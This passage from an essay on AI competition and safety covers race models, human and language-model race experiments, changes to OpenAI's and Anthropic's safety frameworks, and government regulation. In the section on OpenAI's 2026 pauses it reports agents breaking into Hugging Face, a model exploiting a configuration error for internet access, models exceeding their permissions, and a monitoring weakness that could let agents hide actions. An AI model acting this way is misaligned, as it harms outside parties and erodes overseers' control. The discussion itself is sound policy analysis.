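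Suppose a common rule made all three developers spend the same share of their compute on capability research, set at the level that maximised their joint payoff. That share would be 0.06%, down from 50%. The same stretch would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the best version would take 30 months and leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

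Two forces make racing differ from the common rule. In the *contest* for a commercial prize, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The *shared hazard* is an externality, because a catastrophe would ruin all three companies but each considers only its own loss, which is a third of the total. Gan removes the forces separately and together.

| What Gan removes | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
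|---|---|---|
| Nothing (racing) | 50% | 75% |
| The contest | 0.33% | 12% |
| The shared-hazard externality | 3.1% | 33% |
| Both (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the shared hazard closes only 39%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap and the shared hazard 35%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 44% and the shared hazard's rises to 56%. So even within the model, whether commercial rivalry is the main cause of the gap depends on how dangerous one believes AI to be.

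The contest's importance in the 75% case also partly reflects how Gan built the model. A developer under the common rule accepts another month of delay if it lowers the accumulated hazard by 0.25%, the monthly discount rate, while a racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3%. Impatience and the shared hazard explain only 0.75 percentage points of that 8.3%, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest to account for the speed the model assumes. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest can account for that speed.

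In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two developers to 81% with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect that achieving it would leave them worse off, presumably because a rival's version would endanger them anyway. Mergers could therefore lower the risk in some circumstances, but they could also add to worries about the power of a few large companies.

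### Restraint, openness and the White House Accord

In Gan's model, a developer can slow down alone, contrary to what developers often say, but doing so achieves little. If one of the three cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The two rivals still generate danger and still compete with each other. A promise by all three to follow the rule wouldn't hold either, because each could improve its odds of winning the prize by speeding up again.

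Complete openness slows the race as much as the common rule does. If every developer published each finding about capability immediately, nobody could get ahead by working faster. Each developer's research would move all of them forward together, and Gan shows that each would then weigh the full danger of its work against the benefit of finishing sooner.

Companies that release open models are much less open than this. They publish late and keep some research private, which restores part of the advantage of being first. Their findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the theoretical model leaves out. Even ideal openness removes the danger of racing only if the danger is that developers lose control of their own systems, as the theoretical model assumes. It does not account for criminals who might use the published findings.

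Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies voluntarily accepted internal controls and outside audits in September 2026. The Accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model each company gains as much from speeding up as before, and the race doesn't slow. This result follows almost directly from the model's setup, because the developers in it choose only their research share and the Accord doesn't change that choice.

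In Gan's model, if audits led each developer to raise its safety work from 5% of compute to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The developers would also raise capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. With the same safety work under a common rule, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. Gan also considers audits that make safety research more productive, and finds that faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work. Audits could do more good than these figures suggest if they uncovered a dangerous model in time for a company to withdraw it.

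### Competition that makes products safer

The race models assume that working on safety makes a competitor fall behind, but working to prevent ordinary mistakes may help it compete. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one developer provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers' questions. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it faces penalties. Both the agencies and the developer can pay for extra training to reduce such errors.

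Competition makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. An agency that makes fewer costly errors can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. For two equally placed agencies whose services are fairly good substitutes (halfway between unrelated and identical on Tsoy's scale), his formulas imply that a quarter of what one gains from a small improvement is the other's loss. A single owner of both agencies wouldn't count that quarter as a gain, and so would spend less on safety. The incentive to take business from a rival also drives Gan's contest, but developers there do it by arriving sooner rather than by making fewer mistakes.

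Tsoy's result concerns competition among firms that use AI, so it gives little reason to think that a race among frontier developers would have the same effect. Tsoy also excludes catastrophes. In the model, the firm that uses the AI bears the losses from the AI's errors, so it has no reason to invest in preventing harms that fall only on others. The developer may also spend too little on safety, because the fees it negotiates don't fully reward it for the benefits its customers receive. A legal minimum raises safety in the model, but a very strict one cuts profits and might drive the developer out of the market.

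### An experiment with human players

These models depend on assumptions about how people respond to rivals, which experiments can test. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them up and asked each to run a company developing a technology. The experiment used the round payoffs in Han's table. Safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. From the fifth round on, each race had a one in five chance of ending after each round, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players won 50 each if they tied.

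The winner could also suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Losers faced no such risk. Over an average race, two players who always chose safe would have earned 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe would have expected about 61 points each at the 10% maximum, slightly more than if both had played safe, but about 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

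The researchers registered two main hypotheses before the experiment. They expected players to choose unsafe less often when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, to predict unsafe choices. The results supported neither hypothesis. Play at 60% and 90% was practically indistinguishable, and attitudes to risk had no significant effect. The maximum may have mattered little because one unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe. In a nine-round race, one unsafe round gives the winner only a 10% chance of a setback, even at the highest maximum.

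The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onward. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players whose first move was unsafe were also more likely to play unsafe later.

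The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe more often, but after two safe moves the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (*p* = 0.048, against *p* = 0.113 in the other). When the player had just made an unsafe move and the rival a safe one, the estimates instead show players who were ahead as slightly more inclined to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. They also caution that each move depends on the whole history of the race, so the figures don't show that one player's unsafe move caused the next.

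A larger problem for the argument against racing is that every participant had a rival. Without a group that developed the same technology alone, the experiment can't show that competition made people less safe. It does give some support to Fudenberg and Koh's idea that competitors' restraint depends on what the other side does. But the participants were individuals playing for small stakes, while a company's board has more time to think and answers to shareholders and regulators.

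### Language models as players

Pham and colleagues, who include both researchers from the human experiment, gave the same game to AI systems, and the results varied widely between models. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 17% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People averaged 56%, close to the 54% of another small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano. Although these averages were similar, a rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, whereas nothing predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well.

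The researchers also tested races with three to five players. Without personality instructions, GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 33% of its moves when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which is what we would expect if fear of falling behind drives unsafe play. When told to be a bold risk-taker, it played unsafe more often when leading than when last. Adding players had no consistent effect across models.

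The models also may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues examined a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. In a related test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The effect of presenting the game through different stories then depended on which letter stood for which word, though the game was the same. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for human participants in experiments like this, and an AI system's cautious play in a game is weak evidence that it would be cautious elsewhere.

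### What the models leave out

None of the race models counts the good that faster AI might do for the public. In Gan's model, developers gain nothing from serving customers before the race ends, and patients who would benefit from an earlier cure don't appear. Counting such benefits would weaken the case for a common rule that nearly halts research for years, while counting the public's losses from a catastrophe would strengthen it. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to slow down if they cared about harm to society as well as their own profits.

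The race models' most serious omission for this argument is harm to workers and to people's rights. In these models, safety protects the competitors themselves, because a disaster destroys what they are racing for. Counselling for the people who screen training data, by contrast, may not improve the developer's own chance of success. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that wanted to win would have a reason to drop such a precaution and no selfish reason to keep it. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on a danger that the firms share, which would also be missing here.

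The models also treat safety as a single quantity, so they can't represent a developer that tests its systems more thoroughly but treats its workers worse. Gan's common rule could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6% without changing the pay or deadlines of the people who screen training data, or the material they have to look at.

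## What AI companies and governments have done under competitive pressure

In models of AI competition, developers drop precautions because a rival might otherwise get ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written a version of this reasoning into their *safety frameworks*, the published rules on which dangers a developer tests for and how it responds to finding them. Governments have also cited foreign rivals when loosening or delaying AI rules.

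Such statements are evidence that competition lowers protections, but companies and governments have other reasons to drop a rule. It may cost too much, they may never have liked it, or they may have learned that it doesn't work. Blaming rivals also sounds better than admitting that a rule was expensive. To show that competition was the cause, we need some reason to think they would have kept the protection without rivals.

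### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this statement drew criticism.

The full clause is more restrictive. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released such a system before it relaxes its own safeguards. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must still be more protective than the rival and share information to prove it, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

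The clause is based on the idea that a safeguard does less good once a rival has dropped it. If a rival's chatbot will explain to anyone how to make a pathogen, a refusal from OpenAI's chatbot protects fewer people, because an attacker can use the rival's instead. The refusals still get in the way of doctors and chemists with innocent questions, so the case for the safeguard is weaker. A public laboratory with no customers might reach the same conclusion, so if OpenAI used the clause, that wouldn't prove it was afraid of losing business.

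Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10, with OpenAI at 8, a second company at 7 and a third at 3. If the third company releases a dangerous system, OpenAI is allowed to lower its safeguards to just above 3, and so is the second company if it has a similar clause. Neither may go below 3, so they can't keep undercutting each other. But the least careful company now sets the lower limit for the others, and if it cuts its safeguards again, they may follow. The condition about overall risk gives some protection against this, but the protection is weak if each company counts only the small risk that its own change adds.

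The clause allows OpenAI to relax safeguards only in the area where a rival has acted, such as biological weapons. It doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards have fallen. If OpenAI later relaxed its safeguards against biological weapons but kept those against hacking, the rival's conduct would be a better explanation than cost-cutting, which would probably affect both.

In the same revision, OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion, a model's ability to change people's minds, as one of the dangers the framework covers. It said that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and that it would rely instead on measures such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigns. It didn't mention rivals. Competition may have played a part in this cut too, but nothing in the documents points to it.

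### Less time for testing

OpenAI published its new risk framework shortly after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. People familiar with the testing told the Financial Times that some testers now got days with a new model, while GPT-4's testers had got months. They blamed pressure to release models quickly.

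OpenAI gives a different explanation for the change in its methods. It says it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, so it has built automated tests that "can keep up with this faster cadence". Every model the framework covers goes through these tests. OpenAI's internal safety group can then ask for a slower "deep dive", which might include laboratory studies or experts trying to misuse the model. If a model scores below the warning level on the automated tests, the group may decide to do nothing more.

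A shorter review isn't necessarily a worse one, because automated tests can do in hours what used to take people weeks. But they may miss something that a deeper review would have found. Checking this would require comparing how many dangerous abilities came to light only after release under the long reviews and under the short ones. Competition would be a more likely cause if OpenAI cut testing most when a rival was about to launch a model. The evidence needed to check either point isn't public. The "faster cadence" doesn't settle the matter in OpenAI's favour either, because OpenAI decides how often to release models, and its rivals' launches are one obvious reason to release them often.

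### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's framework used to include a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would otherwise pause. Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the framework. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment because of what it expected rivals to do.

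The change mostly concerns future safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. But it used to promise to protect sufficiently dangerous future models from theft by hostile states. It now recommends this for the whole industry and won't commit to doing it alone.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency". The second version went further by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It was published in October 2024, six months before OpenAI announced its own clause. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to promise strong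 future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were less careful. It now promises weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

Many people had believed the promise was binding. One commenter on the forum LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had described it as binding more than a dozen times. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it.

Anthropic and the person who led the rewriting explain the change differently. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: the evidence of danger was too ambiguous to persuade others to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest safeguards would be very hard to achieve alone. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even an extensive laboratory trial hadn't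 shown that the risk was high. On security, it cited the research institute RAND, which found in a report that the highest level of protection against theft is "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, says it was mainly about "learning from design flaws". Under the old rules, he writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), Anthropic would have had to pause, possibly for years, if it had declared a model dangerous enough. This created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models weren't dangerous. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he has felt the pressure himself.

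The press put more weight on competition. Duffy and Eadicicco's CNN article, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, says the company was responding to competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks this explanation leaves a lot out but isn't wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* points to the Pentagon's pressure on the company at the time. The timing suggests that this pressure may have played a part, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year.

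It is unclear whether Anthropic would have kept its promise if it had had no rivals. A monopolist would also have had trouble with ambiguous tests and unattainable security, but it could have paused without losing its place in the industry. Karnofsky says slowing down might be right for Anthropic if it could be sure other developers would do the same.

Anthropic commits to this in an appendix to the policy. If it builds an extremely powerful model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such an argument, it will also delay if necessary to match their safety. So Anthropic would treat the same danger differently depending on its rivals' progress and safety. Of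 all these cases, this is the best evidence that competition lowered a protection, although it concerns what Anthropic says it would do, and nobody has seen it tested.

These conditions are hard to meet, because one careless competitor is enough to free Anthropic from its promise to match the others. In the appendix, Anthropic also promises more broadly to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces. But this promise covers only safeguards that would cost Anthropic no more than they cost the competitor, and Anthropic won't necessarily delay a model to keep it. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and kept the appendix.

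Karnofsky argues that the companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because some developers just behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. But a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, since it does best by cutting a protection that the other side keeps. His objection works only if those developers would also reject a pause that applied to everyone. In that case, a voluntary agreement can't solve the problem, and governments would have to impose a pause.

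### OpenAI's pauses

Semafor reported that, around the time of Anthropic's change, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Karnofsky didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a safety framework. In August 2026, however, OpenAI slowed down on its own.

Two events led to this. In July, OpenAI's *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Early evidence then suggested that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

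Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI stopped much of its other research until the work could be moved to more secure systems, and reported significant costs and delays. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. If the monitoring raises a serious alert, staff should now stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

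PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes an OpenAI statement that the company had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the slowdown followed from the company's commitment to step in when its models' abilities outran its ability to keep them safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. A safety framework did affect the pace of development in this case, but whether this proves Karnofsky wrong depends on whether a few weeks count as significant.

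OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models altogether. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, which revealed previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

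OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. But by November, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra as its flagship.

These cases count against the idea that competition always pushes protections down, because OpenAI, one of the leading developers, accepted real delays while its rivals kept working. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful. A company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, and by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A model that exceeds its permissions is also a bad product. Because the developer bears part of the harm from these failures, it has a reason to prevent them even in a race. The pauses therefore provide little evidence of how competition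 affects protections that benefit only other people.

Competition may still have made the pauses shorter. Resuming training despite known serious problems would be good evidence of this, but outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI did so. On 22 October, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. Altman's call for industry-wide safety standards suggests that he saw acting alone as a disadvantage, though a chief executive might want common standards for other reasons, such as burdening smaller rivals.

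### The American case for fewer rules

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is based on the idea that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. It tells federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they decide where to spend AI-related money, so a state with strict rules might get less. It also orders a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations to see whether any burden AI innovation too much. But the plan also calls for some protections, such as government tests of leading models for national security risks and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen.

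Ideology explains some of this better than rivalry with China, which is the stated reason for much of it. Under the plan, officials are to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on managing AI risks. That guidance is voluntary, so removing them would hardly help American developers overtake Chinese ones. The Republican Party had also promised in 2024 to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it attacked as both left-wing and bad for innovation. Some of the rules would probably have gone even without competition from China.

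The clearest appeal to competition came from Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The ban didn't become law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, treats it as the high point of the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. He accepts national security as the goal but argues that deregulation doesn't achieve it and that the belief depends on three false premises.

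1. Deregulation gives a country a lasting lead.
2. Rules slow innovation down a great deal.
3. Racing ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

Abiri disputes the claim about a lasting lead, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He concludes that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for an advantage that disappears within months. But the same figures could support the other side, because a country whose lead lasts only months could lose it if a rule delayed its developers by a few months. Even a short lead might be decisive if the first country to automate AI research then moved further ahead.

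On innovation, Abiri says that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that companies report working more smoothly under well-designed ones. He also draws on research about environmental regulation, including a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. But much depends on how the rules are designed. Publishing a safety framework is a small burden for a developer, while the security measures that OpenAI imposed on itself in August caused significant delays. A required pause would be a greater burden still. The evidence from environmental rules may therefore apply to only some AI rules.

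In his argument about security, Abiri expects deregulation to make hacking and disinformation easier in the near term, later to help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually to lead countries to deploy systems they can't control. The strongest reply is that a country's rules bind only developers who operate there. If China builds powerful hacking systems anyway, strict American rules might leave the United States facing the same threat with weaker defences. Abiri's point about how fast AI spreads offers an answer, because adversaries may soon be able to copy whatever American developers build. That is a good reason for rules that keep thieves and criminals from getting dangerous models, but a weaker one for rules that mainly slow developers down.

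Abiri makes a good case against the extreme view that any gain in speed is worth any loss of safety. He doesn't refute the more moderate view that a government should drop only rules that cost a lot and protect few people, and parts of the Action Plan fit that view.

If Abiri is right that deregulation doesn't deliver the advantage governments seek, a country would gain by keeping its rules even if no other country did. He writes that each nation's sprint for advantage makes all of them vulnerable, but this would differ from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by cutting protections whatever the others do. Governments would be making a mistake, and they would need better advice more than a treaty. Abiri himself says the belief in deregulation survives because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

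### Rules that governments delayed or added

The European Union has postponed the part of its AI Act that matters most for everyday rights, the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 but will now start in December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the EU moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

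The European Commission's main explanation for the delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. It also presented the delay as part of a package to help European businesses compete, and had declared in April 2025 that it wanted Europe to become a global leader in AI. The late standards would have been a reason to wait even without foreign competition. If the EU postpones the duties again once the standards are ready, or weakens them, competition will be the more likely explanation. Whatever caused the delay, job applicants and borrowers have to wait longer for the protection the duties would give them.

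European rules for developers of general-purpose models became stricter over the same period. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from these developers, test their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules also apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so they are product rules in a large market, like California's exhaust limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act and exists alongside the company's Preparedness Framework.

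American states have also added protections despite federal pressure. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect employee whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or job applicants, and has required them to tell people when they use it in decisions such as hiring.

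The laws on frontier developers require transparency more than any particular level of safety. California's law lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and justifies the change. Karnofsky doesn't think lawmakers have come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a safeguard would slow the industry, and find it much easier to require what companies already do. If he is right, a company that drops a voluntary promise also makes it harder to turn that promise into law.

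Anthropic replaced its pause commitment with measures that included regular reports on the risks of its models. Williams and Freund note that the information in these reports seems broadly similar to what California's law and the EU's code for AI developers already expect companies to provide, though Anthropic publishes its reports. So the law already required part of what Anthropic offered, but not the commitment to pause.

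The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is weaker than these laws. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the agreement in court. The Accord adds a little to what the federal government asked of them before, so it isn't an example of falling protections. But competition may have kept it from going further, which would be regulatory chill. Showing that would require evidence that the government considered binding rules and rejected them for fear of falling behind China, because a president who dislikes regulation might have preferred a voluntary agreement anyway.

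### Which conditions for a race to the bottom are met

A race to the bottom requires that protections are costly, that cutting them brings an advantage, that customers or capital move to whoever cuts them, and that no minimum standard limits the cuts. The evidence clearly supports only the first condition. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays from its security measures, and Anthropic considers the strictest safeguards very hard or impossible to achieve alone.

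Whether a developer gains by cutting a protection depends on the protection. Anthropic says the burden of its current safeguards against helping people make chemical and biological weapons has been reasonable. It kept them when it rewrote its policy, and its model still led a widely cited ranking in November. A rival that dropped such safeguards might gain very little. But a developer that paused for a year could fall a whole generation of models behind. This would explain why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause but kept these safeguards.

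There is no good evidence that customers or investors have left a developer because it was careful. OpenAI's pauses were too short to be much of a test. Companies seem to believe this would happen, and that belief can be enough to make them lower a protection. Fear of China can be enough to make governments do the same.

Only some places set minimum legal standards for AI. The EU can now fine frontier developers, and California can punish a company that hides its safety rules or breaks them. But none of these laws would have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise, and the EU has postponed its minimum standards for high-risk uses.

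The claim that competition lowers protections therefore holds best for promises about costly future measures. It is plausible but unproven that competition reduces the time companies spend on testing. For safeguards that developers already use, the 2026 record more often counts against the claim, at least where a failure would also hurt the developer.

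## How a race to the top is supposed to work

OpenAI had self-interested reasons to pause in 2026, since few customers want an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers. Supporters of a race to the top hope to extend that kind of self-interest. If developers attract customers and staff by being careful, their rivals will have to become more careful too, and competition will raise protections instead of lowering them.

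### Anthropic's version of the idea

Anthropic has done the most to popularise the phrase. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel from the end of November, explains how careful practices should spread. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Good staff prefer a responsible employer, so rivals match its practices to avoid losing them. Anthropic's published analyses of risk also help the public to oversee the whole industry.

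Amodei's evidence comes mostly from recruiting. Many of Anthropic's hires joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media.

This is plausible, because few people can do the work and every frontier developer wants them. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so nobody else can check his account. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but cautions that a candidate who wants to seem a good fit for Anthropic may praise a practice that had little to do with the decision. The rival company would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

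Anthropic has shown that a company with a reputation for caution can do well. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 it was winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a stock market listing on the way. This doesn't show that caution caused the success, since customers may simply have liked how well Claude writes software.

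### The argument for getting there first

A race to the top works by changing how trailing companies behave. If they copied all of the leader's safeguards, it would matter much less who won. People often confuse this with the argument that careful developers must build powerful AI before careless ones do, but Amodei rejects that reading of his phrase.

The two ideas are harder to separate in practice. Amodei says that a leading company can do more to pull the others up, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company that is behind can still pull others up to some extent, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to push so hard for the lead. Amodei does care which countries get there first, saying that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

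In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, took opposite sides in a dispute over this argument. Alexander had written a post against what he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if the race will go on without them. Their worried employees should quit, even if they think their company is better than its competitors. Worried countries should restrict AI even if others won't.

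Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. As *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) summarises it, the careful companies widen their lead as much as they can until AI is about to become dangerously superhuman. They then pause together, use the lead to make one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up. If all the careful people had quit by then, nobody would be left to carry out the plan.

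The plan's success depends heavily on how long the lead would be. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Alexander it was "extremely wild" to expect to solve the problem with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander put the chance that a really good version of Plan C would work at 90% or more. He thinks the overall chance of an AI catastrophe is 25%, and that a really good Plan C would cut it by a little more than half. His 90% figure therefore combines two guesses and doesn't include an estimate of how long the safety work would take.

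Buterin's objection is mainly moral. He asks people to act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same, a principle he says he learned partly from Alexander. Plan C fails this test because every developer that believed itself to be the careful one would speed up. He also borrows Alexander's distinction between weapons that favour whoever is right, such as logical argument, and weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. A technical lead looks like a weapon that works equally well for anyone. Buterin concludes that Plan C is equivalent to the openly domineering plans of some American technologists, though he grants that it makes sense to those pursuing it and has only "medium confidence" in his own view.

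Alexander could reply that Plan C is meant for a world in which others refuse to cooperate, so asking what would happen if everyone behaved well is little help. But the history of the industry gives Buterin some support. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google to control the technology, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to prioritize safety more. Each new careful developer also added competition for the others. Settling the matter would require showing whether careful developers speed up the race more than they make its result safer, and neither writer has tried to measure that.

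A company also has options between stopping for good and racing. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) says that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped capability research, defines the pause to suit its own teams, and moves staff to safety work and products. If no other company pauses, it starts training again. It would lose some time but keep the people that Plan C requires.

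Such a pause would also set an example for rivals to copy, which brings it close to a race to the top. Rivals would have to copy it, because one developer's restraint achieves little in Gan's model. Irving himself points out that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had responded, and that companies don't tend to act on such evidence.

### When safeguards pay

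A simple example shows how much customers would have to care about safety. Two firms, A and B, share a market worth 10 equally, and each can adopt safeguards that cost 2. If only one firm adopts them, the other takes customers worth 1.5 from it, perhaps because its product comes out sooner. Other customers prefer the safer firm and, if they can tell which one it is, move business worth *v* to it. The table lists A's earnings first and B's second.

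| | B keeps | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 1.5 + *v*, 6.5 − *v* |
| **A skips** | 6.5 − *v*, 1.5 + *v* | 5, 5 |

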